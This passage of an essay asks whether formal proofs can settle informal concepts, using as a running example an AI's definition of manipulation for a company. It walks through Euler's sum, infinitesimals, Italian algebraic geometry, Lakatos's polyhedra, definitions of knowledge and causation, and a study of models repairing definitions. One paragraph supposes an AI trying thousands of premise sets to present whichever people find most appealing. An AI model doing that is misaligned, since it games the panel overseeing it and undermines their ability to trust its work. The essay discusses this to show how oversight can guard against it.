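However, the more uncertain premises an argument has, the less likely it is that all of them are true. Someone who is 95% sure of each of seven premises, with independent doubts about each, should be only about 70% sure that all of them are true (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). The conclusion may be true even if a premise is false, and we can test how much depends on a premise by changing it. Turing assumed that a person changes one symbol at a time, but Gandy allowed any number of simultaneous changes and obtained the same class of functions, so doubts about that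 premise matter much less than they first seem to.

### Open texture

Another objection is that there may be no fact for the premises to get right. In the 1940s the philosopher Friedrich Waismann observed that everyday concepts do not come with rules for every possible case, a feature he called "open texture". We know what a cat is, but if a creature that looked like a cat grew to an enormous size, or came back to life after dying, our use of the word would not settle whether to keep calling it a cat. Stewart Shapiro, a philosopher of mathematics, has argued that calculability had open texture before the 1930s, and that the logicians who defined it were partly deciding what to count as calculable.

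Kalmár provides a possible example. He was willing to call a function effectively calculable if people could work out each of its values in finitely many steps, even if they needed a different method for each value. Turing described a sequence that no machine can compute and said that, as far as anyone knew, people might still be able to find as many of its digits as they wanted, although they would keep needing new methods. Kleene thought such a procedure could not be an algorithm, since nobody could explain it in advance.

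Hilbert and Ackermann had asked for a single method that would work for every formula, so a collection of unrelated methods would not have answered their question. The purpose of the definition therefore settled the case in Kleene's favour, though ordinary usage in 1930 may have left it open. Shapiro himself accepts that we can prove claims much like the Church–Turing thesis, which makes sense if the proof comes after we have sharpened the notion.

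Kreisel was more optimistic about informal notions in general. He thought that people who find ambiguities in a traditional notion tend to expect them never to end, when a few distinctions are often enough. But his examples were notions such as mechanical process, set and logical validity, which logicians already used in fairly uniform ways. We have less reason to expect a few distinctions to be enough for "manipulation", whose meaning varies from field to field.

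### Premises about manipulation

Suppose the AI now improves on a bare definition of manipulation by giving the company a few premises about manipulation and a Lean proof that they imply the definition. The company's panel has to check that the Lean version of each premise means the same as the English version, which Lean cannot do, and then judge whether the premises are true.

A squeezing argument is unlikely to work here. The AI might propose, as a narrow condition, that deliberately planting a false belief in someone to change what they do is manipulation. It might propose, as a wide condition, that all manipulation changes what a person does by some means other than giving them accurate information. Sulking until someone gives in meets the wide condition but not the narrow one, so no theorem can show that the two conditions coincide. As with tallness, the argument would leave the cases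 between the two conditions unsettled.

But the company only wants to promise that its systems do not manipulate people, and the wide condition is enough for that. If every case of manipulation meets the condition, and the AI proves that the company's systems never do anything that meets it, then the systems never manipulate anyone. It doesn't matter that the condition also covers harmless things such as compliments.

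The panel would then have one main claim to judge, and could reject it with a single counterexample. One counterexample is a salesman who frightens a customer into buying an alarm by truthfully describing every burglary in the neighbourhood without mentioning that they were spread over thirty years. The AI could widen the condition to include selective use of the truth, but each widening would make the theorem harder to prove and the promise more restrictive. A system that satisfied a very wide condition might not be able to encourage a discouraged student.

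The AI could also propose a premise that is much easier to accept, such as that an influence is not manipulation if the person would approve of it once they understood how it worked. But most of the difficulty remains in deciding what "would approve" means, just as part of the difficulty about calculation remained in deciding what "undeniably computable" means. Someone who has become dependent on a chatbot might approve of almost anything it does. The company could look for such premises by asking people with opposing theories of manipulation to apply each premise to the same cases. If their answers differ in the same way as their theories, the premise has not made the question easier.

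The AI might also try thousands of sets of premises and present the one that people find most appealing. The company can partly protect itself by asking what each premise contributes. For each one, the AI would have to either prove the theorem without it or describe a case where all the other premises hold and the theorem fails. Lean could check either answer. If one premise was that people influence each other only by changing beliefs, the case might be someone who influences others by sulking, and the panel would probably find that easier to judge than the premise.

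## How mathematicians judged results before they had rigorous definitions

Eighteenth-century mathematicians worked with infinite sums and infinitely small quantities, although nobody could define either exactly. Later mathematicians found exact definitions and rechecked the old results. We therefore have many claims that were first accepted on informal grounds and later proved or disproved. We have no comparable set of claims for most of philosophy.

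### Euler's sum

In 1735 Leonhard Euler announced the value of the infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, whose denominators are the squares of the whole numbers. Leibniz, Jakob Bernoulli and Johann Bernoulli had all failed to find it, according to ThatsMaths' *The Basel Problem* (2021).

Euler started from a rule about polynomials. If a polynomial equals 1 when x = 0, we can write it as a product with one factor for each of its roots, the values of x that make it zero. With roots 2 and 3, for example, it is (1 − x/2)(1 − x/3). Euler applied this rule to the sine, which is not a polynomial but which we can write as one that never ends:

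sin x = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …

1. Dividing by x gives 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − …, which equals 1 when x = 0.
2. Its roots are the other places where the sine is zero, namely π, −π, 2π, −2π and so on.
3. By the rule for polynomials, it equals (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…, where each factor covers a pair of roots.
4. If we multiply this out, the coefficient of x² is −(1/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …).
5. That has to match the −1/6 in the first line, so the sum is π²/6.

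Euler had no justification for step 3. Suppose we multiply the expression in step 1 by e^(x²). The result has the same roots and still equals 1 when x = 0, but its x² coefficient is +5/6. The same steps would then give −5π²/6 as the value of a sum of positive numbers.

### What each check added

George Pólya used this case in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) to explain how a person can reasonably believe something before proving it. In his account, Euler treated the factorization as a conjecture and tested its consequences. A conjecture becomes more credible when one of its consequences turns out to be true, and much more credible when that consequence would have been unlikely otherwise. A true conjecture always passes such a test, so the likelihood ratio for a passed test is 1 divided by the chance that a false one would pass.

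Euler's first test was numerical. Adding up the terms directly was impractical, because it takes about a million of them to get six decimal places right. But he had been calculating approximations since 1731, according to the online magazine *Plus*, and had found a way to rewrite the sum so that about fifteen terms are enough. *The Secret Life of Numbers* (2006) gives his figure as 1.644934, which matches π²/6 to six decimal places. Euler had this number before he had the formula, and a worthless method would be very unlikely to produce a formula that matched it so closely.

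Numerical agreement can still mislead. Every count so far of the prime numbers up to a given limit has been lower than a standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the count exceeds the estimate infinitely often. It probably first does so near 10³¹⁶.

Euler also tried his method on a problem whose answer he already knew. The expression 1 − sin x is zero at π/2, −3π/2, 5π/2 and so on, and each of these roots counts twice. Writing the expression as a product and comparing the coefficients of x gives 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … = π/4, which Leibniz had found in the 1670s by other means. Euler considered this a great confirmation of his method. The x⁴ coefficients in the original problem gave him another prediction, that 1 + 1/2⁴ + 1/3⁴ + … equals π⁴/90, or about 1.082323, which he could also check by arithmetic.

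None of these tests examined step 3 itself. A second derivation avoids it altogether. Some years later Euler gave a more rigorous proof of his own, and Somers (2026), in *The Basel Problem*, describes another that uses Fourier series, which express a function as a sum of waves. Between −π and π,

x² = π²/3 − 4(cos x − (cos 2x)/4 + (cos 3x)/9 − …).

Setting x = 0 gives 1 − 1/4 + 1/9 − … = π²/12. If S is Euler's sum, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, its even-numbered terms add up to S/4, and changing their signs subtracts S/2. So S − S/2 = π²/12, and S = π²/6. This derivation does not use the roots of the sine, so even someone who rejects Euler's factorization has to accept his answer.

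Euler's factorization was also correct, but his reason for it, that the sine behaves like a polynomial, was not valid. In 1876 Karl Weierstrass proved that the roots of a function of this kind determine it except for an extra factor, such as the power of e in the example above. For the sine, that factor is 1.

### Infinitely small quantities

The calculus that Newton and Leibniz invented in the seventeenth century had a similar history. To find how fast x² grows, Leibniz would increase x by an infinitely small amount, dx. The square then grows by 2x·dx + dx². Dividing by dx gives 2x + dx, and he would drop the remaining dx because it is infinitely small, which leaves 2x.

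The philosopher George Berkeley objected to this kind of reasoning in *The Analyst* (1734). A mathematician has to treat dx as nonzero to divide by it, and then as zero to drop it. Berkeley mocked Newton's version of these quantities as "the ghosts of departed quantities". He did not dispute the answers, but he thought mathematicians reached them by making two mistakes that cancelled out.

Mathematicians had no good reply for nearly a century but carried on anyway. They had some justification, because they could check many of the answers. In November 1758, for example, Alexis Clairaut used the calculus to predict that Halley's comet would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month. It did so on March 13.

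In the 1820s Augustin-Louis Cauchy based the calculus on limits, and Weierstrass later gave limits their modern definition. The rate of change of a function f at x is d if, for every positive number ε, there is a positive number δ such that

|(f(x + h) − f(x))/h − d| < ε whenever 0 < |h| < δ.

For x², the fraction equals 2x + h. It differs from 2x by exactly the size of h, so we can always choose δ = ε. We never have to set h to zero or drop a term.

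The exact definitions also exposed mistakes. In 1821 Cauchy stated that if an infinite series of continuous functions, whose graphs have no jumps, has a sum at every point, then that sum is continuous too. Five years later Niels Henrik Abel pointed out an exception, the series sin x − (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 − …. It equals x/2 until x reaches π, where it drops to 0. Mathematicians corrected the theorem by adding a stronger condition, now called uniform convergence.

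In the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson gave infinitesimals a rigorous definition. He constructed a larger system of numbers, some of which are greater than zero but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and every other such fraction. Each finite number in the system is infinitely close to exactly one ordinary number. The rate of change of x² is the ordinary number closest to 2x + dx, which is 2x. Leibniz's last step, dropping the dx, becomes a kind of rounding, which avoids the contradiction Berkeley objected to because dx is never set to zero.

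Robinson needed twentieth-century logic to do this, so his work explains why the old reasoning was safe but does not show that anyone in 1734 knew why. People still find the old idea useful. *On proof and progress in mathematics*, by the topologist William Thurston, puts the ratio of two infinitesimal changes first in a list of ways to think about rates of change.

### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

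Informal judgment worked much less well in Italian algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques sorted surfaces of this kind into a few large families. Later mathematicians confirmed the result, which De Toffoli and Fontanari call a historic breakthrough in *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry*. But because the equations use complex numbers, each surface has four ordinary dimensions and nobody can picture it. The Italians relied on trained geometric intuition, which Castelnuovo described in 1928 as the small flame "that can guide us in the dark forest".

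The American algebraic geometer David Mumford assessed the work of Castelnuovo, Enriques and Francesco Severi in an email headed *Re: Errors in Mathematics* (Mumford 1994). He described Castelnuovo as completely rigorous. Enriques, as far as Mumford knew, never published anything false, and he openly admitted that some of his proofs did not cover every case. Severi began with brilliant and correct discoveries, but in the 1930s and 1940s he published books that Mumford called "full of garbage".

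The school's most famous difficulty was with a theorem that two numbers measuring a surface in different ways are always equal. Enriques published a proof in 1904 and Severi another in 1905. Mathematicians accepted both for about fifteen years, until Severi noticed in 1921 that they relied on the same unproved assumption (De Toffoli and Fontanari 2023, *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics*).

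The mistake came from reasoning about infinitely small changes. Enriques had counted the curves infinitely close to a given curve and assumed that they belonged to continuous families of actual curves. A parabola illustrates the danger. If we move along the line y = 0 from the origin by an infinitely small dx and ignore dx², as Leibniz did, we seem to stay on the parabola y = x², even though the line and the parabola meet only at the origin.

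Henri Poincaré had already proved the theorem in 1910 using analysis, so there was little doubt that it was true. The Italians wanted a geometric proof, but a student of Severi's failed to find one in 1938, and Enriques and Severi also failed in 1942. Mumford gave one in the 1960s using new tools from Alexander Grothendieck. In *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest* (2011), he credits Enriques with a nearly complete proof that had the right ideas about infinitely close curves but lacked precise definitions. He considers it about as rigorous as Leibniz's calculus.

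Some of Severi's other claims were false. In 1946 he published a supposed proof that a surface of degree 6 can have at most 52 nodes, points where the surface pinches like the tip of a double cone. Mathematicians have since found one with 65. The table lists some errors for which we know roughly how long they lasted, including two from outside Italy.

| Claim | Faulty argument | Fault found | The claim itself |
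|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours are enough for any map | Kempe, 1879 | 1890 | True, proved in 1976 |
| Enriques's theorem on surfaces | Enriques, 1904 | 1921 | True, proved in 1910 by analysis |
| Dehn's lemma, about discs in three-dimensional spaces | Dehn, 1910 | 1929 | True, proved in 1957 |
| Severi's inequality between two measures of a surface | Severi, 1932 | 1983 | True, proved in 2005 |
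| A fixed number of parameters describes all sets of points on a surface, up to a certain equivalence | Severi, 1934 | 1968 | False for many surfaces |

According to *Complex surfaces of general type*, the proof of the inequality failed because Severi had assumed that every surface of the relevant kind has one of two properties, and some have neither. Mumford found the error in the last row. *On the Infinitesimal Theory of Chow Groups* (2014) says that his result helped complete the collapse of the Italians' intuitive approach.

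De Toffoli and Fontanari distinguish between rigor and what a community accepts as rigorous. In a healthy field, most accepted proofs could be turned into formal ones. The Italians' standards had drifted away from this, and Severi's position made it harder for others to object. He was the only mathematician in the Accademia d'Italia and the founder and president for life of a national institute of mathematics. When someone has that much power over the people judging his work, they will accept more of his false claims, so their approval is weaker evidence that a claim is true.

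Enriques was also better at testing his ideas, and he complained that Severi had moved on to a more general theorem "instead of clarifying the matter in the easiest case". Outsiders did most of the repair, with Oscar Zariski and André Weil rebuilding the subject on exact algebraic definitions in the 1940s and 1950s.

### Jaffe and Quinn against Thurston

The mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn used the Italian school as a warning in 1993. Physicists such as Edward Witten had begun to produce striking mathematics from physical intuition, without proofs, and some mathematicians were starting to imitate them. Jaffe and Quinn argue in *Theoretical mathematics* that proof does for mathematics what experiment does for physics. Without proof, speculation goes astray and nobody knows which results are safe to build on. Speculation can also create what they call a dead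 area, where people have little reason to spend years proving a theorem properly because someone else has already taken the credit for it.

Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn wanted mathematicians to call unproved results conjectures instead of theorems, and to leave a major share of the credit for whoever found the proof. One of their examples was Thurston's theorem about the geometry of certain three-dimensional spaces. They said that he had never fully published the proof and that the claim had become a roadblock for many researchers.

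Thurston replied that his experience had been the reverse. Early in his career he published proofs of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Most people left the subject within a couple of years, partly because his papers were hard to follow and partly because they thought he would prove everything himself. When he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he chose to focus on explaining his way of thinking. He sent notes to about 1,200 people and left theorems for others to prove, and the field flourished. He also held that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about its ideas, and only secondarily because they check formal arguments. He pointed to Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts judged basically correct from its main ideas long before anyone could check the details.

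Jaffe and Quinn pointed out in their response that the details of Wiles's proof were still inconclusive in December 1993. The proof had a gap, which Wiles repaired in about a year with the help of his former student Richard Taylor. The experts had been right about the theorem and the main ideas, but only people working through the details could find the gap. Thurston was also right about his own larger conjecture, that all three-dimensional spaces break up into pieces with standard geometries, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003.

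In Atiyah et al.'s *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, the geometer Michael Atiyah wrote that mathematicians had since proved many of the physicists' formulas by other methods, which gave him more confidence in the physicists' arguments. Pólya thought Euler's results supported Euler's method in the same way.

The history suggests that unproved work does the most harm when its author presents it as proved. When Castelnuovo used an unproved principle in 1889, he said so, arguing that such attempts can be useful if the author states what he has assumed. Severi did not warn his readers that he was relying on unproved assumptions.

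### Checking old judgments by computer

In the same set of replies, the mathematician Morris Hirsch asked whether anyone could rely on the classification of finite simple groups. He thought it overwhelmingly probable that the proof, which was about 15,000 pages long, contained mistakes, and he had heard that some parts were unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith completed the main missing part in 2004. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas 2015) reports that mathematicians were still rewriting the whole proof by hand in 2015. In a 2024 discussion among Lean users, one participant thought it hopeless for people to formalize a proof of that length and suggested it as a challenge for AI (Lean community 2024).

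Axiom's Lean proof of October 2026 met that challenge. The company reported that the work had exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Hirsch had expected such mistakes, but the theorem that group theorists had been relying on was true.

Other formalizations have exposed faults in long-accepted proofs. In 2024, during work towards a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Antoine Chambert-Loir found an error in a 60-year-old proof, and mathematicians quickly repaired it (Wheeler 2024). Kevin Buzzard, who led the project, had expected a repair to be possible, because mathematicians had used the theory built on that proof so heavily since the 1970s that a serious fault would have come to light. In 2026 Axiom's system found a gap in the proof of Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that people who start with the same beliefs cannot agree to disagree. According to QOSHE's *Economists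 have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), Aumann had stated an assumption without proving it. The economist Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times, asked his colleagues about the gap, and they told him that Aumann had known about it.

Computer checks can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a since-fixed bug that let Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot. Anthropic's genuine 13-million-line formalization took about eleven days.

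These audits probably make the old judgments look more reliable than they were, because people choose to formalize famous theorems that many others have used. Mathematicians debated a similar worry in 1994. When someone claimed that no false theorem had ever served as the foundation for others, another correspondent answered that we forget the false ones. Barry Mazur, in a letter that Mumford (1994) posted as *False theorems in print?*, replied that the collapse of a whole theory would be hard to forget. As an example of how errors stay contained, he noted that the Italian geometer Gino Fano often quoted a paper by his colleague Morin that contained a serious mistake, but used only the correct parts.

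### What the reliable results had in common

Mathematicians could check Euler's sum and the calculus numerically, but not the worst of Severi's claims. The nearest equivalent in his subject was to work out a simple example in full, which he tended to skip.

Other people also used the reliable results for new purposes. This is evidence that a result is correct only if they would have noticed a mistake. Someone who uses a false theorem will sooner or later reach a contradiction or a wrong number, but they have to be able to recognize it. Severi's theories rested on one another, and his readers could not easily tell when a conclusion was wrong.

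Several derivations with little in common supported Euler's sum. Enriques's theorem had two proofs by 1905, but both relied on the same unproved assumption, so the second added very little support. Poincaré's later proof added much more because it used different methods.

A purely philosophical claim doesn't give a number that can be checked by calculation. It may have several derivations, but each usually depends on a premise that opponents can deny. Philosophers reuse each other's claims, but a false one rarely leads to a result that everyone recognizes as wrong. People may still find a counterexample to a philosophical claim, as mathematicians did to Euler's formula for polyhedra in Imre Lakatos's account.

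The AI's definition of manipulation is in this position. The AI could follow Pólya's advice and test a surprising consequence of the definition, such as users later regretting the decisions that the definition classes as manipulated. But people also regret decisions that others influenced honestly, and some never regret being manipulated, so the company would have to decide how much regret counts as confirmation.

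Reusing the AI's definition of manipulation would not do much to expose its flaws either. If engineers build bridges with a wrong formula, some of the bridges fall down. But if ten companies adopt the definition and their systems nag users into buying subscriptions, their monitoring software will look for false beliefs, find none, and report no manipulation.

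## Counterexamples and the repair of definitions

Critics can keep looking for counterexamples to the AI's definition of manipulation, such as a person who sulks until others give in, and the AI can repair the definition after each one. Mathematicians and philosophers have long worked on definitions this way. This has sometimes given them a better concept, but in other cases they are still making repairs.

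### Euler's formula and its exceptions

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. In 1750 Euler noticed that if a polyhedron has V corners, E edges and F faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler checked prisms, pyramids and other shapes, and Cauchy published a proof in 1811.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos used what happened next to show how mathematics grows. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, presents it as an argument between a teacher and a class of pupils, and puts the real history in the footnotes. In the teacher's version of Cauchy's proof, we imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber:

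1. We cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. We have lost a face, so we now need to show that V − E + F = 1. For the cube, 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. We draw diagonals until every face in the flat network is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. For the cube, 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. We remove the triangles one at a time, working from the outside. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a corner, so the total again stays the same.
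4. One triangle is left, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

In 1890 the mathematician Ernest de Jonquières still thought that this proof had ended all doubt, although Simon Lhuilier had published exceptions in 1812–13. Lhuilier had noticed crystals in a friend's mineral collection that had other crystals inside them. A cube with a cubic hollow breaks the formula in the same way.

| Shape | Corners | Edges | Faces | V − E + F |
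|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubic hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Picture frame made of four pieces that meet at the corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Small cube standing in the middle of a larger cube's top face | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Kepler's "urchin", with 12 five-pointed stars as faces | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |

### Ways to respond to a counterexample

One of the pupils responds to the hollow cube by denying that it is a polyhedron, saying it is two polyhedra, one inside the other. When a classmate produces the picture frame, the first pupil adds another condition to his definition to exclude that too. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. It can save any theorem, and the classmate sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as a shape for which the formula holds. Real mathematicians came close to doing so. In 1852, Ludwig Schläfli refused to count the urchin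 as a genuine polyhedron because it did not satisfy the formula.

Another pupil accepts the urchin as a polyhedron but counts its faces as 60 triangles instead of 12 stars. It then has 90 edges and 32 corners, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2.

A more modest response is to accept the exceptions and restrict the claim. A third pupil limits the formula to polyhedra without hollows or tunnels. When more exceptions turn up, he restricts it further to convex polyhedra, which have no dents. The teacher objects that the pupil can't be sure he has excluded every exception, and that he may have ruled out too many shapes, since the formula holds for many dented ones. The pupil has also chosen his restriction without looking at the proof.

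The teacher's own method is to find the step of the proof that fails and make what it assumes a condition of the theorem. Step 1 fails for the picture frame because we can't stretch the frame flat after removing a face, so he limits the theorem to polyhedra that we can stretch flat this way. The small cube on top of a larger one meets this condition, but step 2 fails for it. The top face of the larger cube is now a ring around the smaller cube, and a diagonal from the ring's inner edge to its outer edge doesn't cut it in two. So he adds the condition that any diagonal must divide a face into two pieces.

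Testing shapes without examining the proof can mislead us. Suppose the front and back of the picture frame are each one flat ring. The count is then 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. Steps 1 and 2 both fail for this frame, but the two failures happen to cancel out, so it still satisfies the formula.

### How the concept of a polyhedron changed

Lakatos has a pupil called Pi defend the monster-barrer. Pi says that the early mathematicians had in mind convex solids and a few with mild dents, and the formula was true of those. In 1794 Adrien-Marie Legendre defined a polyhedron as any solid bounded by flat faces, which unintentionally included hollow cubes and picture frames. On Pi's account, the critics had stretched the concept, and the pupil who kept adding conditions was only trying to state what everyone had originally meant.

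The proof then led mathematicians to a new concept. The rubber argument works equally well for a globe with a map drawn on it, provided that no country or sea is ring-shaped. The shape therefore doesn't need flat faces or straight edges, but we must be able to inflate it into a sphere. Later mathematicians studied surfaces instead of solids and found a more general formula. If a closed surface has g tunnels and none of its faces has a hole, then V − E + F = 2 − 2g. This formula also covers the old exceptions. The picture frame has one tunnel, which gives 0. The hollow cube has an outer and an inner surface, each of which contributes 2, so the total is 4.

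*Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), a post on a mathematics blog, agrees that the formula had picked out a class of shapes worth defining, but disputes that proofs and refutations bring such changes about. Lakatos's own footnotes give this objection some support. J. C. Becker, who worked on the formula in 1869, was fascinated by Bernhard Riemann's idea of how the parts of a surface connect, published in 1851 in work on functions. Mathematicians repaired the theorem about polyhedra partly with a concept they already needed for something else.

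### Definitions of knowledge after 1963

Philosophers began to repair the definition of knowledge as soon as Gettier had refuted the old one. In 1963 Michael Clark proposed that a justified true belief counts as knowledge only if it doesn't rest on anything false. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock falsely assumes that the clock is working, so on this definition they don't know the time.

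Alvin Goldman described a harder case in 1976. A man drives through an area with many fake barns, which are only fronts, and happens to look at the one real barn. His belief that it is a barn is true, reasonable and apparently based on nothing false. Many philosophers think he does not know that it is a barn, because any of the fakes would have fooled him. The case also counts against Goldman's own earlier proposal, that the fact must cause the belief, since the real barn did cause his belief.

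Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that, roughly, you know something only if, were it false, you would not believe it. The driver fails this test. If he hadn't been looking at a barn, he would have been looking at a fake and still believed it was a barn. Saul Kripke replied by supposing that the real barn is red and the fakes cannot be painted red. If the driver had not been looking at a red barn, he would not have believed that he was. By Nozick's test, he can therefore know that he sees a red barn but not that he sees a barn.

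In 1994 Linda Zagzebski explained why these repairs keep failing. Suppose a definition of knowledge requires a true belief that meets some further condition, one that usually but not always makes a belief true. We can then describe someone whose belief meets the condition but is false through bad luck, and change the story so that unrelated good luck makes the belief true. This person meets the definition but does not seem to know. The recipe works against every definition of this form. A condition that guaranteed truth would block it, but would seem to exclude much of what we ordinarily count as knowledge. Timothy Williamson concluded in 2000 that we cannot break knowledge down into simpler parts, and that we should instead use it to explain notions such as evidence.

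People also disagree about the cases themselves. When researchers have asked people without philosophical training about the fake barns, many have said that the driver does know.

### Halpern and Pearl's definitions of causation

Actual causation is causation between particular events, such as a car's faulty brakes and an accident. A simple definition, which lawyers call the but-for test, is that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, repeats a well-known counterexample in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and shatters it. Billy's throw would have shattered the bottle anyway, so Suzy's throw fails the test, but we still want to say that it was the cause.

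In 2001, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition that describes a situation by variables and equations. It lets us change some of the other facts before applying the but-for test. For example, if Billy had not thrown, Suzy's throw would have made the difference. The definition must restrict which facts we may change, because otherwise Billy's throw would also count as a cause. Most of the later revisions concern these restrictions.

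| Version | Main rule | A counterexample to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | We may imagine other facts being different, within limits | Ann loads Bob's gun, but Bob does not shoot. Carl shoots a prisoner dead. Ann's loading counts as a cause of the death. |
| 2005 | The effect must also still happen if we make only some of the imagined changes | A bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned. The antidote counts as a cause of the drinker's survival. |
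| 2015 | We may only hold facts as they actually were | An assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has added the antidote. The antidote counts as a cause of survival. |

In the shooting case, Ann's loading makes a difference if we imagine that Bob shoots and Carl does not. The 2005 rule blocks this, because if we change only what Carl does, the prisoner lives.

The 2015 version handles the bottle case well. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so we hold that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy did not throw. The bottle then survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because if we remove it, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle, whichever actual facts we hold fixed.

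But the new rule also implies, awkwardly, that if lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to burn down a forest, neither is a cause by itself. The two together are a cause, and each is part of it. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, reports that Halpern later suggested treating a part of a cause as a cause. The antidote in the unpoisoned coffee case then counts as a cause of survival again, because it and the assassin's restraint together form a cause. Halpern deals with such cases by also considering what is normal, which allows us to ignore possibilities stranger than what really happened.

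The verdict also depends on how we describe the situation. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge in *Causes and Explanations* that one event can cause another in one model and not in a closely related one. In an example about a vote on a ranch, Halpern thought that two of the five voters had caused the result, but his 2015 definition picked out only one. When he added variables showing which voting rule had decided the matter, the definition picked out both. He saved his definition much as the pupil saved the formula by counting the urchin's faces differently. Halpern has a better defence than the pupil, since the extra variables describe something people may care about. But a definition is harder to refute if its defender can also revise the model.

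According to Beckers, dozens of papers have tried to improve on Pearl's original account of causation, mostly by finding examples it gets wrong and building a definition that gets them right. He thinks this cannot lead to agreement, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions about them. He starts instead from the principle that a cause is a necessary part of a set of events sufficient for the effect. He finds six exact meanings for "sufficient" and two for "necessary", which give twelve definitions. One is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition, but Beckers recommends another, which he says does better on Halpern and Pearl's own examples.

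He added another rival, and more have followed. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) proposes a more abstract definition that includes Halpern's as a special case. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reviews several existing definitions, argues that none should be the definition of actual causation, and describes the cycle of proposals and counterexamples as ongoing. Halpern wrote in 2015 that he knew of no way to argue convincingly that a definition is the right one.

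### Why the polyhedron case went better

For most of the shapes, the mathematicians agreed about the numbers. Anyone who calculated corners minus edges plus faces for the hollow cube got 4, but they disputed whether to call it a polyhedron. In the fake barn case, though, people disagree about whether the driver knows there is a barn, which is the fact a definition of knowledge should get right.

The mathematicians also had a proof, and a counterexample showed them which step was wrong. By asking why the picture frame could not be stretched flat, they learned something about all shapes with tunnels. A philosopher faced with the driver counterexample to Clark's definition has no proof to examine, so it is much harder to tell whether a repair fixes the underlying fault or only that case.

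Mathematicians could also change which concept they studied. They did not have to keep the old meaning of "polyhedron", and surfaces turned out to be more interesting. A philosopher who wants to understand knowledge cannot just switch to a neater concept, and neither can a court that has to decide who caused a death.

Research on causation has some of the advantages of mathematics. Anyone can work out what each of Halpern's definitions implies for a given model, and researchers have proved theorems about how the definitions relate. But they do not always agree on which answer is correct.

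Even in mathematics, somebody has to decide how far a concept can be stretched to produce a counterexample. Another of Lakatos's pupils, Kappa, points out that a determined critic can refute any statement by stretching its words. He argues that 2 + 2 can be 5, since two articles weighing two pounds each, in a box that weighs a pound, make a five-pound package. A classmate replies that we should stop stretching a concept when doing so no longer helps knowledge grow, which is sensible but not an exact rule.

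### Language models that repair definitions

Philosophy students sometimes play a game in which one person defines a concept, another finds a counterexample, and the first repairs the definition. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models play it. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple starting definitions for ten nouns and ten verbs. For example, he defined a friend as someone you like who also likes you. In each round, one copy of a model described a realistic case that the current definition got wrong, and another copy revised the definition. The reviser was told not to change the concept, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions.

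In the longer version of the experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. Each concept had six separate chains of definitions, for 6,000 rounds in all. In the shorter version, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the counterexamples and the repairs for 10 rounds, again in six chains per concept. In half the chains, the models saw all the earlier counterexamples and repairs, and in the other half they saw only the current definition. Opus 4.5 also judged whether a sample of the counterexamples were valid and scored definitions for accuracy and conciseness.

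Over the 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. The accuracy score rose a little in the first two rounds and then stayed level, while the conciseness score fell from 4.9 out of 5 to 1.7. The share of counterexamples that were valid fell from 48% to 9%. Drucker and Mahowald found that the longer definitions tended to become lists of special cases, despite the instructions.

Opus 4.5 did better against itself, with 36% of its counterexamples valid over all rounds, compared with 21% for the mixed group. The share fell from 69% for its first counterexamples to between 17% and 30% from the sixth round on. Seeing the history made almost no difference in either version. Some definitions also went back and forth. In the chains about experts, the requirement that an expert understand principles appeared or disappeared about four times per chain.

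These percentages depend on the judge, so Drucker and Mahowald compared its ratings with people's. They and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 counterexamples from Opus's early rounds, without knowing which round each came from. Opus accepted 60% of them, while the five people accepted 32% on average. The figures for the whole experiment are therefore probably too generous to the models.

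Opus's rejections were much more reliable than its acceptances. Human raters agreed with about 90% of its rejections but only about 47% of its acceptances. Of the 300 individual human ratings, 108 disagreed with Opus, and in 96 of these the rater rejected a counterexample that Opus had accepted. In one disputed case, Opus accepted children's make-believe as a game without rules, but four of the five raters did not think that make-believe without rules is a game.

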